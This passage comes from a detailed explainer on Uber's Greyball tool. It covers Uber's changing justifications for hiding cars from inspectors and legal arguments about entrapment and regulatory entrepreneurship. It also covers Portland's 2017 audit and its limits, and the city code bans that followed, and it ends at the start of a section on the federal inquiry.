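In a 2022 statement to the Post, Yoo said that her team had set policies to protect the company's data and had made clear that the policies were not meant to hinder cooperation with regulators. She said she would have acted immediately to stop anything illegal or improper if she had learned of it. Her answer applies mostly to the kill switch, since deceiving an inspector about nearby cars, as Greyball did, is not an obvious way to protect data. A former European lawyer for Uber, speaking anonymously, said that colleagues had objected to Yoo about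 the kill switch, without success.

The people who decided to use Greyball on officials seem to have worked mainly in operations. Former employees told the Post that operations executives had taken control of a tool built to fight fraud and used it against governments. Their account fits the Times's naming of Graves and the jobs of the managers in the emails. Schmahl managed operations, and Gore-Coty ran a region.

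Gore-Coty also wrote to staff in 2014 that a "very good playbook" already contained the tactics "to fight enforcement", ICIJ reports. Unless he meant a different document, this supports the Times's account of a playbook and weakens the impression Uber gave Portland in 2017 that none existed. He did not answer ICIJ's questions about it. In a statement, he said he had been "young and inexperienced", had too often followed superiors "with questionable ethics", whom he did not name, and regretted some of the tactics.

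Thibaud Simphal, who ran Uber in France, joined a January 2016 discussion about building an alternative version of the app. "Point is more to avoid enforcement," he wrote. Managers were thus still considering such methods a year after the Brussels operation, though the exchange doesn't show that Uber built the second app. Simphal replied in 2022 that Uber had publicly acknowledged past practices that did not comply with countries' rules, and that he had dealt with public authorities in good faith. He and Gore-Coty were later convicted and fined for complicity in operating an illegal transport service, not for deceiving inspectors.

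Jill Hazelbaker, a senior vice president at Uber, said the company would not "make excuses for past behavior" that conflicted with its present values. She said that it had not used Greyball since 2017, and that 90 per cent of its employees had joined since Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as chief executive that year. She conceded misconduct in general terms but did not confirm that Uber had used Greyball in any particular European city.

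The case against Kalanick is much stronger for the kill switch than for Greyball. His Amsterdam email is a direct order to cut off the computers, while neither the Post nor ICIJ quotes any order from him to greyball an official. Spurgeon said that he had never authorised or directed Greyball's use "for any illegal purpose", and that Uber had designed and used it to protect drivers from attacks by taxi drivers. She also said that no enforcement agency had ever accused him or anyone else at Uber of an offence related to the tool. Her denial leaves open the possibility that Kalanick knew staff were tagging inspectors but considered it legal, especially since Uber argued in cities such as Portland that the taxi rules did not apply to it.

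## How did Uber justify Greyball, and do the reasons hold?

Uber first defended Greyball as a way to keep out dangerous and dishonest riders. Within a week it banned the tool's use against regulators, and by 2022 it said it should never have used such tools. In between, it argued or implied that Greyball protected drivers, that officials were colluding with taxi companies, that stings were entrapment, and that inspectors were breaking its terms of service.

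### Uber's changing account

On 3 March 2017, the day the Times article appeared, Uber emailed reporters a statement, which Chatterjee (2017) quoted for Reuters in *Uber used secret tool to deceive authorities*. Uber wrote that the programme refused rides to "fraudulent users" who broke its terms of service, such as people who wanted to hurt drivers, competitors who wanted to disrupt the business, and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings' meant to entrap drivers".

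WRAL TechWire's *Uber's two-front war* (2017) treats Uber's words about stings as an acknowledgment that it had used Greyball against regulators, though only those working with its opponents. Uber's wording suggested that opponents booked the rides and officials helped them, but in Portland the inspectors had tried to book rides themselves. An unnamed Uber employee was blunter, confirming to Reuters that the company had used antifraud techniques to hunt for suspected undercover police and regulators, and adding that it had not used Greyball in the United States for more than a year.

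Five days later, Sullivan mentioned neither the opponents nor the stings. He mentioned regulators only to forbid staff to use the tool against them in future. He didn't say whether they had done so before, although the ban would have had little point if they hadn't. Uber could still use Greyball for everything else, but ITPro's *Uber faces criminal investigation over 'Greyball' tool* (2017) wrongly reported that Uber had banned the software itself. According to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017), Uber said it had used the tool only against passengers who harassed or threatened drivers, but the same article quoted Sullivan's much longer list of uses.

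Uber's lawyers gave Portland a different account in a letter of 21 April, which ITPro quotes. They wrote that Uber had used Greyball "exceeding sparingly" in the city. They did not recognise the Times's description of the software, and they said that Uber used the term and the technology in "a host of ways" that should not concern the city. They also admitted that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city identified as belonging to government officials.

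A city has few inspectors, so a company trying to avoid them never needs to tag many people, even in a city of Portland's size. Uber tagged seventeen accounts there and used Greyball from 5 to 19 December 2014. That was nearly the whole time it had a reason to, because its unlicensed service ran only from 5 to 21 December.

When the Guardian reported on the Uber Files in 2022, Uber no longer defended Greyball and said that such tools "should never have been used", according to the article on Occupy SF. It disputed one claim, saying it could find no evidence that staff had gathered cardholder details to choose whom to greyball. Kalanick's spokeswoman still described Greyball as protection for drivers. New managers have their own motive for disowning their predecessors, so Uber's change of position doesn't prove that its earlier reasons were bad.

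### Attacks on drivers

Taxi drivers had attacked Uber's drivers in France, India and Kenya, and an attacker could find a car through the app as easily as a customer could. Safety could even justify the deception, since an attacker might keep waiting for a ghost car but would respond to a ban by opening a new account. Uber also had to act on suspicion, so it could have tagged some officials by mistake.

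If Uber had tagged officials by mistake while searching for violent taxi drivers, its Portland list should have contained mostly taxi drivers and perhaps a few inspectors, but nearly all the accounts belonged to officials. Uber also knew that the man in Schmahl's Munich email was an official. A former executive told the Washington Post, in the article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that Uber had sometimes used Greyball to thwart violent opponents who were hunting Uber drivers. So Uber probably did use the tool for safety, but that doesn't explain why it tagged inspectors.

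Kalanick's spokeswoman also argued that regulators knew about the assaults on Uber's drivers. If so, Uber could have told them how it was hiding cars from attackers and exempted their inspectors. Regulators could have known about the attacks without knowing about Greyball or agreeing to be targeted by it.

Some officials behaved in ways that could frighten a driver. WRAL TechWire reports that taxi regulators in Las Vegas wore ski masks when they confronted an Uber driver. That gave Uber good reason to complain about how those regulators carried out their checks, but it is a much weaker justification for hiding cars from an inspector in Portland, where a driver risked a fine or losing his car.

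Leaked messages raise doubts about how much Uber's managers cared about safety. Fortune's *Violence guarantees success* (2022) describes a top executive in India who urged managers to focus on growth even when "fires start to burn" and told them to "embrace the chaos". Kalanick's spokesperson said Kalanick had never suggested taking advantage of violence at the expense of drivers' safety. These messages weaken the safety argument less than the Portland accounts do, because a company can run a tool that protects drivers even if one of its executives is careless about violence.

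### Collusion in Tampa

Officials in Tampa, Florida, did run stings with taxi companies. FOX 13's *Buckhorn* describes emails from the Hillsborough County Public Transportation Commission, which regulated taxis and limousines there. On 2 May 2016 its chief inspector asked the owner of Yellow Cab of Tampa for "at least 3 volunteers". Employees of taxi and limousine companies then ordered Uber and Lyft rides, and the drivers who turned up received $700 tickets. The commission's director, Kyle Cockream, said it normally paid its decoy passengers and had used industry volunteers in only three operations. He conceded that using them had not been a good idea, but he would not waive the fines.

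The cooperation went beyond the stings. O'Donnell (2016) reported in the Tampa Bay Times that Cockream had forwarded a bill analysis by the commission's lawyer and lobbyist to the owner of Yellow Cab. He had also assured a limousine operator that the lobbyist was raising concerns about a ride-hailing bill. Uber's spokesman accused the commission of a "top-to-bottom culture of collusion". Cockream answered that regulators normally talk to the companies they oversee, and that he would talk to Uber and Lyft too if they were legal. That is a fair defense of meeting with companies, but it doesn't justify sharing the commission's own legal advice with one that had a stake in the bill. The commission's chairman called sharing the analysis inappropriate.

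Small limousine operators had a similar complaint. The Institute for Justice represented several of them in a suit against the same commission over its minimum fare, which the institute said existed only to protect large taxi and limousine companies from smaller competitors. The institute was arguing for its clients, but its case and the emails together make Uber's suspicion of the commission reasonable.

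The dates don't support Uber's explanation. The Tampa stings took place 17 months after Uber had greyballed officials in Portland. If the employee who spoke to Reuters was right, Uber had also stopped using Greyball in the United States by then. The Times didn't report that Uber used Greyball in Tampa either.

In Portland, taxi companies had some influence over who received a permit, but city employees attempted the stings on 5 December. Brussels comes closer to Uber's description because the authorities there paid outside companies to recruit passengers, though that is still quite different from letting taxi companies catch their own competitors.

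Uber and Lyft had other ways to fight collusion. After the emails came out, the Tampa commission voted three to two for an outside investigation of its director, according to WUSF's *Hillsborough PTC Calls For Investigation Of Executive Director* (2016). The companies had already sued the commission over the fines. In November the commission voted four to three to let them operate legally through 2017, METRO Magazine's *Uber, Lyft now able to operate in Tampa, Fla.'s Hillsborough County* (2016) reports. The companies won in public, though the fight was long and drivers received fines in the meantime.

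### Entrapment

Entrapment has a narrower meaning in American criminal law than in Uber's statement. It is a defence for people whom government agents induced to commit an offence they were not already disposed to commit. Courts in some states instead ask whether the agents' methods would have tempted a normally law-abiding person. An officer who merely gives someone the opportunity to break the law does not entrap them.

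An ordinary sting on an UberX driver falls on the permitted side of that line, because the driver had already opened the app to receive requests and the inspector's request looked like any other customer's. Uber did more to persuade people to drive illegally than the inspectors did, by offering $500 for a first ride and promising to pay drivers' fines, but pressure from a private company does not count as entrapment.

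The Los Angeles drivers who stopped for a pleading woman had a better argument, because they did not normally pick up strangers from the street and the police had appealed to their sympathy. But Greyball could not have stopped that sting, which took place outside the app. In Tampa, using competitors' employees was unfair to the drivers but put no extra pressure on them to accept the ride.

Entrapment is also a defence raised after someone is caught, and a court then examines what the officers did. The defence applies less clearly to civil fines, though a driver could still complain of unfair treatment. Greyball prevented the booking, so no court had to decide whether the sting was fair.

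### Can terms of service keep out an inspector?

A private company can usually choose its customers, within limits such as anti-discrimination laws. An inspector who books a ride conceals his purpose, wastes the driver's time and may cause the driver to lose his car. Uber could reasonably forbid such bookings in its terms and close the accounts of people who make them. Its statement did not name the term that inspectors had broken, but we can assume for the sake of argument that there was one.

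Such a term would justify openly banning the inspector, but it would not so easily justify showing him cars that do not exist. Gore-Coty preferred greyballing to banning because it concealed the refusal of service. Uber would not have needed to hide the refusal if it had only wanted to enforce its terms.

A contract also cannot cancel a duty that the law imposes. A restaurant may turn away a rude customer, but it can't use a house rule to keep out a health inspector. Whether Uber had such a duty in December 2014 was debatable, because it denied that Portland's taxi rules applied to it. From April 2015, the city's pilot rules expressly prohibited blocking officials from the app, and Uber's contract could not override those rules.

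Those rules also undermine Uber's use of the word "fraudulent". Under the permit system, the Portland Bureau of Transportation introduced routine stings in which its officers still posed as customers. Uber had called much the same conduct a violation of its terms, but now that it had a permit and less to fear from inspectors, it accepted the practice as a condition of doing business in the city.

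### Breaking the rules to change them

Defenders of Greyball can also argue that the rules themselves were bad. The libertarian magazine Reason pointed out that the Times had not identified anyone the tool had harmed, apart from officials who could not carry out their stings. Drivers, by contrast, had lost their cars or received tickets.

There is good evidence that taxi rules protected established companies. Kang (2024), in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, writes that Miami-Dade County required passengers to book a non-taxi hired car at least an hour ahead and pay more than three times the hourly taxi rate. New York sold a limited number of taxi permits, called medallions. Their price fell from over $1 million in 2013 to under $200,000 in 2016, after ride-hailing companies arrived, so much of the old price must have come from the lack of competition.

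But Portland's inspectors also enforced rules on insurance, background checks and vehicle safety. A passenger injured by an underinsured driver would have been a victim of lax enforcement, even if nobody could trace the loss to a particular greyballed inspector. Uber's complaint about permit caps and minimum fares did not justify avoiding checks on brakes and insurance. Greyball blocked all of these checks at once by keeping inspectors from reaching the cars.

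The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry called Uber's broader strategy "regulatory entrepreneurship" in a March 2016 draft article, a year before the Times revealed Greyball. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) defines the term as a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. A company starts in a legal grey area, grows "too big to ban", and then asks its users for political support. In New York, Uber added a setting to its app that predicted 25-minute waits under a policy proposed by Mayor Bill de Blasio. Its users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days.

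Barry and Pollman wrote in the earlier draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016) that a motivated entrepreneur can often manufacture a legal grey area, and that the company's first concern is not whether its reading of the law is correct. Uber's history supports this. When its rivals Lyft and Sidecar began using private drivers, Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and Kalanick called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor", according to Kang. He changed his view once Uber launched the same kind of service.

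Barry and Pollman do not offer this as a defence. They expect the strategy to make governments more responsive to business, but think whether that is good depends on one's view of the businesses. Kang is more favourable, arguing that operating without permission can work as an informal referendum because people can try a new service before officials decide whether to allow it. If Uber had waited for approval, regulators and taxi companies might have settled the matter before most residents had heard of the service. Events in Portland give this some support, since by one account a committee of transport-company owners and managers turned down Uber's request there in 2013.

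In Miami-Dade, Uber put more than 10,000 drivers on the road and paid their fines. It then asked its customers to write to the county commissioners. The sponsor of a hostile bill withdrew it within days, and a bill that Uber supported passed a preliminary vote by 10 to 2. Kang contrasts this with Austin, Texas, where Uber and Lyft lost a public vote on regulation by 56 to 44 per cent and left the city. He concludes that the strategy works only when the public wants the service. But he also notes that the Texas legislature later overrode Austin's rules and gave the companies the ones they wanted, despite the city's vote.

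In *Whither Uber*, Edelman (2015) warned that forgiving such companies' violations would start a race to the bottom, in which companies with a culture of ignoring laws would compete best. Greyball, which became public later, fits his warning well. In Balkinization's *Corporate Nullification* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the title phrase for businesses that decide to flout the law.

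In principle, company law supports the critics. In *Corporate Disobedience*, Pollman (2018) explains that founders may charter a corporation only for a lawful purpose. Courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but not to decisions to knowingly break the law. In the full *Corporate Disobedience* article, Pollman (2019) reads company law to mean that corporations should seek legal change through lawful democratic processes, but concludes that directors' legal duties are a poor way to enforce this. A company like Uber may therefore have little to fear from its shareholders, and a city that wants it to obey the law has to rely largely on its own inspectors.

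### Open defiance and hidden evasion

Even if Kang is right about launching without permission, his argument does not extend easily to Greyball. He wants the public to judge a new service by its drawbacks as well as its benefits. Greyball helped Uber show the benefits by keeping its cars on the road, but it hid some of the drawbacks. Inspections were one way a city could learn whether drivers had proper insurance and safe cars. Kang mentions Greyball in a footnote to a sentence about how Uber told drivers to ignore official warnings, paid their fines and avoided detection.

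When an inspector catches a driver, the driver can contest the penalty, and a court can decide whether the taxi rules cover him. The city can also count the violations and report them to voters. But when a greyballed inspector sees no cars, he has no decision to challenge and may not know that Uber has refused him. Kang quotes the law professor Tim Wu, who sees this kind of lawbreaking as an adversarial process in which the public re-examines the purpose of a law, but that process works badly if one side controls what the other can see.

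Barry and Pollman observe that a regulator's firm promise not to enforce a law benefits a company as much as a change in the law. Greyball gave Uber some of that benefit without a promise. Officials had decided to enforce the rules, and Uber secretly made their enforcement less effective.

Uber's conduct still reached court despite Greyball. Portland sued on the first working day after the launch and used the inspector's cancelled rides as evidence. If the two sides had not settled, the hearing on whether to stop the service would have gone ahead with or without Greyball. Greyball did interfere with collecting fines and inspecting individual cars. The fines mattered because they were the city's main way to make the service expensive while the case was pending.

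Schmahl's quotation about disobeying unjust laws suggests a comparison with civil disobedience. Civil rights protesters who held sit-ins broke the law in public and accepted arrest. Kang says that companies like Uber lack the protesters' moral purpose, but Uber did launch openly in Portland, and by promising to pay fines it accepted part of the penalty. With Greyball, Uber neither acted openly nor accepted a penalty. It showed officials a false map, so they could not tell that anyone was disobeying them.

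Lyft's experience suggests that Uber didn't need Greyball. In a court filing that Barry and Pollman quote, New York's attorney general accused Lyft of having "simply waltzed into New York" in defiance of the law. But Lyft told Portland in 2017 that it had never used software like Greyball or tried to evade the city's officials. If that is true, Uber's closest competitor entered the same industry and won legal status in many of the same places without hiding its cars from inspectors.

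## What did Portland's audit find, and what could it not show?

Portland's mayor, Ted Wheeler, and its transport commissioner, Dan Saltzman, wrote to Uber and Lyft on 15 March 2017, twelve days after the Times article. They asked for documents and data, and for a written promise never to use software to evade regulators. They also ordered PBOT to find out how long Uber had evaded the city's inspectors and whether any other ride-hailing company had done the same. PBOT published its audit on 28 April. The agency had learned a good deal about two weeks in December 2014, mostly from Uber's own admissions, but much less about the two years after Uber became legal.

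In the City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news*, senior auditor Minh Dan Vuong recalled a 2016 finding that PBOT had not verified the ride data it received from companies. PBOT officials had said they trusted the figures. Vuong also warned that sending an officer to pose as a customer stops working as an inspection once the company or the driver recognises the officer and behaves differently. PBOT had "no assurance yet against company-level evasion".

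### What Uber admitted

Uber's lawyers sent an incomplete reply on 7 April, and the city wrote back four days later to ask for the rest. On 21 April one of the lawyers, Thomas Perrelli, sent the letter admitting that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation, Uber refused 29 ride requests from tagged accounts between 5 and 19 December 2014.

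Only three of the 17 account holders had asked for a ride. The Portland Mercury reported that one account made 26 of the 29 requests, which leaves three for the other two. The inspector who swore that drivers had cancelled on him four times on the first evening therefore probably held the busiest account, assuming that he used only one account and that Uber's records were complete. If so, most of the refusals that Uber recorded in Portland happened to one officer.

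The 29 refusals also understate the tool's effect, because an official who saw no cars had nothing to book. Two city employees, Bryan Hockaday and Frank Dufay, saw no cars on the first evening. The 14 tagged people who requested no rides may never have opened the app, or may have opened it, seen an empty map and given up. PBOT's published figures do not separate these possibilities.

Perrelli also wrote that Uber had done it because it was "deeply concerned that its driver partners would be penalized financially", according to the Portland Mercury. Uber's first public statement had emphasised fraud and violence, but this letter described a wish to spare drivers fines for breaking the city's rules. Perrelli played down the evasion by listing harmless uses of the same technology, such as changing how cars looked in the app to match a city's sports teams.

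Uber's records showed that it had removed all the tags by 24 April 2015, when the pilot period began and Uber had a permit. Under the City of Portland's *Resolution 37120* (2015), a company that broke the pilot rules, including the ban on blocking officials, faced penalties or the loss of its permit.

### How accurate were the tags?

Of the 17 accounts that Uber admitted tagging in Portland, 16 belonged to officials, so Uber tagged the right kind of person at least 94 per cent of the time. PBOT did not identify the seventeenth person, who could have been an ordinary customer, a taxi driver or an official whom nobody recognised from the account. The figure has no sampling error because it covers every account that Uber admitted tagging in the city. But we can infer little from it about other cities, where staff may have had less time or relied on weaker clues.

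Willamette Week wrote that Uber had identified the 16 as city inspectors, while PBOT called them government officials, a broader term. Hockaday, for example, was an adviser to a commissioner, but he was out on the street that evening trying to book a car, so Uber had as much reason to block him as a code enforcement officer.

The audit does not show how many officials Uber missed. To work that out, PBOT would have needed a list of every official who used the app during those two weeks. Of Uber's 17 tags, 16 were correct, which would amount to 80 per cent of the officials if 20 had used the app, but only 40 per cent if 40 had. The accuracy of the tags therefore does not show how well Uber protected its drivers.

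Some officials got through and took three rides on the first Saturday. The city fined Uber when an officer managed to order a ride, and it imposed 16 penalties in the first ten days. If each penalty followed a different ride, officers succeeded 16 times while Uber refused 29 requests over a slightly longer period, so about a third of their attempts would have worked. This is a rough estimate. City officials considered a request on the app enough evidence for a fine, so some penalties may have followed bookings that Uber then cancelled.

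### The search for later use

Once Uber had a permit, officers who expected a ride would have noticed if it refused their bookings. PBOT mainly looked for a less obvious way to cheat, in which a company recognises the officers' accounts and sends them only its best drivers.

PBOT checked whether companies were sending their best drivers to inspectors by comparing its street inspections, which officers booked through the app, with its walk-up inspections at the airport, where the company had no warning and could not choose the driver. If a company was doing this, officers should have found fewer faults in street inspections than at the airport.

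Between April 2015 and early March 2017, the Portland Bureau of Transportation (PBOT) carried out more than 3,500 of these field audits, which covered taxis and other hired vehicles as well as Uber and Lyft. PBOT reported that ride-hailing drivers failed at similar rates in both places and for similar reasons. To check whether a company was picking older or more experienced drivers for inspectors, PBOT also compared the drivers' ages and how long they had worked for the company. It found no clear difference.

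The most useful part of this evidence came from the city, whose own officers recorded whether each driver passed. According to The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball*, 639 Uber drivers and 381 Lyft drivers broke at least one requirement. PBOT counted audits rather than people, so a driver who failed twice may appear twice. There were only about 3,500 audits of all kinds, so the two companies' drivers must have failed more than a quarter of theirs. That failure rate makes it less likely that the companies were preparing for inspections, because a company that knew when an inspector was calling could have done better.

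But most of the failures concerned paperwork, such as a missing insurance certificate or business licence, and one missing item was enough to fail an audit. A company choosing its best drivers would probably go by passenger ratings, and a highly rated driver might still have left his insurance certificate at home. The failure rate was therefore a poor measure of whether a company had chosen its best drivers.

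Ratings would have been a better measure, and PBOT asked for them. Lyft supplied its drivers' ratings, but Uber said it kept no historical ratings. This is plausible if Uber's system replaced each driver's old average with a new one, but without them PBOT couldn't make the most direct comparison for the company it had most reason to suspect. The companies also supplied the data on drivers' length of service. A company willing to deceive inspectors might also have been willing to alter those figures, though PBOT reported no sign that either company had.

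The comparison could also fail to detect small-scale cheating. Suppose that drivers normally fail 30 per cent of inspections, but those a company picks to send to inspectors fail only 15 per cent. If the company recognised every officer, the failure rate on the street would fall to 15 per cent, and PBOT would be very likely to notice the gap. If it recognised one officer in ten, the street rate would be 28.5 per cent, only 1.5 points below the airport rate. With 1,000 audits in each place, chance alone would produce a gap of two points or more about a third of the time. PBOT's method was therefore suited to detecting widespread cheating, which was the more likely kind because a small group of officers booking rides month after month would be easy to recognise.

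Airport drivers may also differ from other drivers for innocent reasons. If drivers willing to queue at the airport tend to be more experienced and better organised, street audits the company had not manipulated should produce more failures than airport audits. A company that sent good drivers to inspectors in the city would close that gap, producing the similar results PBOT found. Those results are evidence of honesty only if the two groups would have been similar anyway, and PBOT had no independent way to check that.

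A more serious limitation is that PBOT could audit a ride only if a car arrived. If Uber had gone back to refusing officers' requests, as it did in 2014, the refused rides would not have appeared in the audits PBOT compared. The evidence that Uber was not refusing requests came from the inspectors' own experience. Saltzman told the Portland Mercury that the audits did not seem to show that the city's regulators had any trouble inspecting Uber. PBOT could have checked more rigorously by having one officer book from a known city account while a colleague beside him booked from a new one, then comparing their screens. Its list of methods includes no such test.

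PBOT also checked whether the companies were using similar software against ordinary customers. Commissioner Nick Fish had asked whether a company that could hide cars from regulators might also hide them from people in poorer neighbourhoods. PBOT searched the 246 complaints it had received about all hired vehicles for patterns of repeated cancellations or of areas where customers couldn't get a ride, and found none.

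Complaints are weak evidence on this point. PBOT expected hired vehicles to provide nearly seven million rides in 2017, so very few passengers with a bad experience can have complained to the city. People Uber had greyballed would have been especially unlikely to complain, because a customer who thinks no cars are available has no reason to accuse anyone of discrimination.

PBOT acknowledged that finding no evidence of Greyball after April 2015 did not prove that nobody had used it. Jefferson Public Radio (2017) reported in mid-April that Saltzman had asked whether Uber still used Greyball in Portland for purposes other than evading regulators. Uber told reporters that it had not used the tool since 2014 "with respect to regulators in Portland". Perrelli made a broader claim in a letter, writing that Uber had not used it after 2014 to exclude anyone in Portland from getting a ride, according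 to Willamette Week. Neither statement ruled out showing some customers a different app for marketing or safety.

### What other regulators reported

PBOT also surveyed 60 agencies around the United States, and 17 replied. Seven of them had suspected a ride-hailing company of using software to block, delay or deter regulators, and four said they had evidence of it. One agency had only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Others believed an app had blocked or deceived their enforcement teams or the police. PBOT did not name the agencies that gave these answers or publish their evidence.

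About 40 per cent of the agencies that replied had suspected evasion, but the share among all American regulators may be different. Another 43 agencies did not reply, and their answers could have changed the result greatly. The last column of the table shows the lowest possible share, if none of them would have said yes, and the highest, if all of them would have.

| Answer | Agencies | Share of the 17 that replied | Possible share of all 60 |
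|---|---|---|---|
| Had suspected evasion by software | 7 | 41% | 12% to 83% |
| Said they had evidence of it | 4 | 24% | 7% to 78% |

The true share probably lies well inside these limits, but the survey doesn't show where. An agency that had struggled with Uber had more reason to answer questions about Greyball, which would make the problem look more common than it was. The wording may have had the same effect, because PBOT first told the agencies that Uber had built a tool to block regulators and then asked whether they had ever suspected one.

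However, many agencies could not have noticed. Only eight of the 17 inspected ride-hailing cars on the street, and one of those eight checked only for the company's markings. Seven collected data from the companies, and two of those had a procedure to verify it. An agency that never books a ride cannot discover that a company is refusing its bookings, so a "no" from such an agency is very weak evidence that it was not evaded.

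The agencies that answered also varied widely. The Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles and the small city of Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, each counted as one agency. The Times had named Las Vegas, and the Nevada Taxicab Authority replied to the survey, but PBOT did not say how it answered. No Boston agency was among the 17. The survey gives some support to the Times's report that Uber used Greyball in other American cities, but it doesn't confirm its use in any particular city.

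PBOT concluded from the replies that its own system for detecting evasion was well developed. Although PBOT was judging itself, the figures support its conclusion. Portland was carrying out about 1,900 field audits a year, including those of taxis. Among the agencies that gave figures, one reported an average of 240 inspections a year, and another took 120 Uber rides and 120 Lyft rides.

### Lyft's denial and the subpoena

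In a letter of 27 March, Lyft denied using software like Greyball and said that it had never shown riders different versions of its app. Taken literally, the second claim is surprisingly broad for a software company, since even routine tests can involve showing a new feature to some users first. Lyft handed over all the driver data that the city requested, and PBOT knew of no evidence against its denial. But the city cleared Lyft without examining its software, relying only on the company's word and the same field audits.

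Uber still hadn't provided its software, the playbook for its managers, or the criteria it used to decide whom to block. PBOT wrote that this failure raised doubts about whether the city could trust the company. But Bryce Bennett, Uber's general manager for Oregon, said the company had "fully cooperated", according to Reuters' *Portland Plans to Subpoena Uber Over Controversial Software* (2017). Saltzman said the city could eventually review Uber's right to operate if the company defied a subpoena, but added, "We are not ready to go there yet."

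On 10 May the city council voted unanimously to subpoena Uber. The City of Portland's *Resolution No. 37284* directed the city attorney to demand the material Uber had withheld. The Portland Mercury reported that people at city hall could remember only one earlier subpoena by the council, issued about a decade before in a dispute with the electricity company Portland General Electric. The company challenged that subpoena, and the two sides settled before a judge ruled on whether it was legal.

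Portland's city council therefore amended its rule on subpoenas the same day. Under the amended rule, the council can pass a resolution directing the mayor or the city auditor to subpoena witnesses or records. Uber would have to comply unless it persuaded a court to cancel the subpoena, and if it refused, the city could ask a court to enforce it.

Saltzman wanted the material partly to find out whether Uber was using other software tricks the city didn't know about. But some officials privately admitted to the Portland Mercury that they weren't sure what they would do with the software if they got it. The code could have shown what Greyball could do, but not necessarily whom Uber had tagged. To identify those people, the city needed records of individual accounts, and it had to trust Uber to provide all of them.

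Uber complied with the subpoena, according to Saltzman, who announced the end of the investigation in September. Monahan's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* quotes him as saying that the city found "no evidence of discrimination by economic status or zip code". He also told Monahan, "We don't feel there's any greyballing going on with respect to regulators or customers", and said Uber had adopted policies to prevent it. Outsiders have to rely on his summary because the city kept Uber's records secret under its nondisclosure agreement.

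The city imposed no fines or other penalties when the inquiry ended, according to Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017). One likely reason is that the pilot rules made blocking officials an offence only from April 2015, and PBOT had found no blocking after that date. The city had already penalised Uber in December 2014 for operating without a permit, and later gave it one. An Uber spokesman said the company was pleased that the inquiry had closed and would keep working "in partnership" with the city.

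### Did the recommendations become law?

PBOT had recommended two changes to the city code. One would make clear that any attempt to deceive and evade officials could lead to fines, suspension or loss of a permit. The other would attach the same penalties to discrimination based on race, gender, sex or zip code. PBOT also asked for more enforcement staff, technology to capture ride data in real time, and a continued effort to get open, accessible data from the companies.

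Portland's 2015 pilot rules expressly banned blocking officials, but the ban was less prominent in the permanent code that followed. In the December 2015 version of the City of Portland's *Private For-Hire Transportation Regulations*, the section where the ban now appears contained only two general paragraphs and did not mention apps. The council replaced the whole chapter in June 2017, while the Uber inquiry was still open. The reasons it gave in the City of Portland's *Ordinance No. 188483* included stronger deterrents against driving without a permit but did not mention evasion by software.

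The council finally passed the City of Portland's *Ordinance No. 188972* (2018) on 30 May 2018. Its list of reasons doesn't name Greyball, but Northwest Labor Press (2018) reported that the ordinance made the tool explicitly illegal. The 2018 text of the City of Portland's *Private For-Hire Transportation Regulations* contains the ban and notes that the amended section took effect on 29 June. At the council's hearing, Uber's new regional manager, Alejandro Chouza, acknowledged that the company had "made missteps here".

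The ban is still in force. The City of Portland's *16.40.020 Chapter Applies to All Companies, Drivers, and Vehicles* prohibits companies and drivers from blocking city enforcement staff from an app or altering the information it shows them. This covers showing them ghost cars or a false message that no cars are available. The section also mentions blocking or altering an app "for the purpose of thwarting or interfering with" enforcement, which might protect outside decoys working for the city as well as city employees.

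The ban doesn't clearly cover sending the best drivers to inspectors, the trick that PBOT spent most of its audit looking for. A company that did this would not be blocking inspectors, and might not be changing anything on their screens. PBOT had proposed penalties for any attempt to deceive and evade officials, which would have included this trick. The city might instead try to use another section of the chapter, which prohibits "willful deception", according to its heading.

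The City of Portland's *16.40.930 Civil Penalties and Penalty Table* sets modest fines of $1,250 for a first offence, $2,500 for a second and $5,000 for a third within 36 months. Together they come to $8,750, less than the single $10,000 fine the city had threatened in December 2014. By 2018 Uber and Lyft drivers were providing between 300 and 700 rides an hour in Portland, so the expense would have been negligible for either company. The city can also suspend or revoke a company's permit for blocking its officials, which would hurt the company much more than a fine.

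That threat works only against a company that has a permit. The rules apply to unlicensed companies too, but Uber had no permit to lose when it greyballed officials in 2014. If a company repeated Uber's launch today, the city would have to rely on fines and its powers over unlicensed driving. In 2017 the council described unlicensed driving as a criminal offence that can lead to arrest and the impounding of the car.

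The second recommendation also became law in substance, though some of it was already law. Vuong had pointed out in March 2017 that companies and drivers had to accept any ride request. The City of Portland's *16.40.240 TNC Operating Responsibilities and Prohibitions*, last amended in July 2026, requires companies to accept requests from anywhere in Portland and to adopt a policy against discrimination by race, sex, gender identity and other characteristics. Fines for breaking these rules start at $1,000, and the city can suspend or revoke a permit after repeated offences.

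PBOT made less progress on data. It had wanted technology to capture ride data in real time, but the current code requires companies to report only once a month, and the city generally keeps the reports confidential. Under the code, the reports may include data such as the number of rides that the driver or company declined, counted separately from those that the customer cancelled. Separate counts could help the city detect a company that was accepting officers' bookings and then cancelling them.

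Portland's auditors found in *Transportation Bureau has implemented most audit recommendations for private for hire vehicles* (2020) that Uber and Lyft had not been making this distinction in their reports since 2017. PBOT did not ask the companies for the missing figures until February 2020. Even complete figures would not reveal every greyballed user, because someone who sees an empty map never makes a request for the company to count.

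PBOT's inspections had improved more by then. The bureau had set a goal of inspecting at least 30 per cent of permitted drivers at random each year. With more than 10,000 people driving for Uber or Lyft in 2018, that would mean over 3,000 inspections a year, compared with about 1,900 at the time of the Greyball audit. The auditors were also satisfied that PBOT had dealt with their earlier recommendation to make inspections a surprise to both drivers and companies.

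## What came of the Justice Department inquiry, and could Greyball have been a crime?

Federal prosecutors had opened an inquiry into Greyball by early May 2017, and Portland closed its own in September without penalising Uber. There is no public record of a federal charge over Greyball, or of the Justice Department or Uber saying that the federal inquiry had ended. Greyball also did not fit easily under the federal criminal laws that lawyers had in mind. Those laws mostly deal with hacking, theft of property and interference in federal proceedings, whereas Uber had used its own app to deceive city inspectors.

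### The grand jury subpoena

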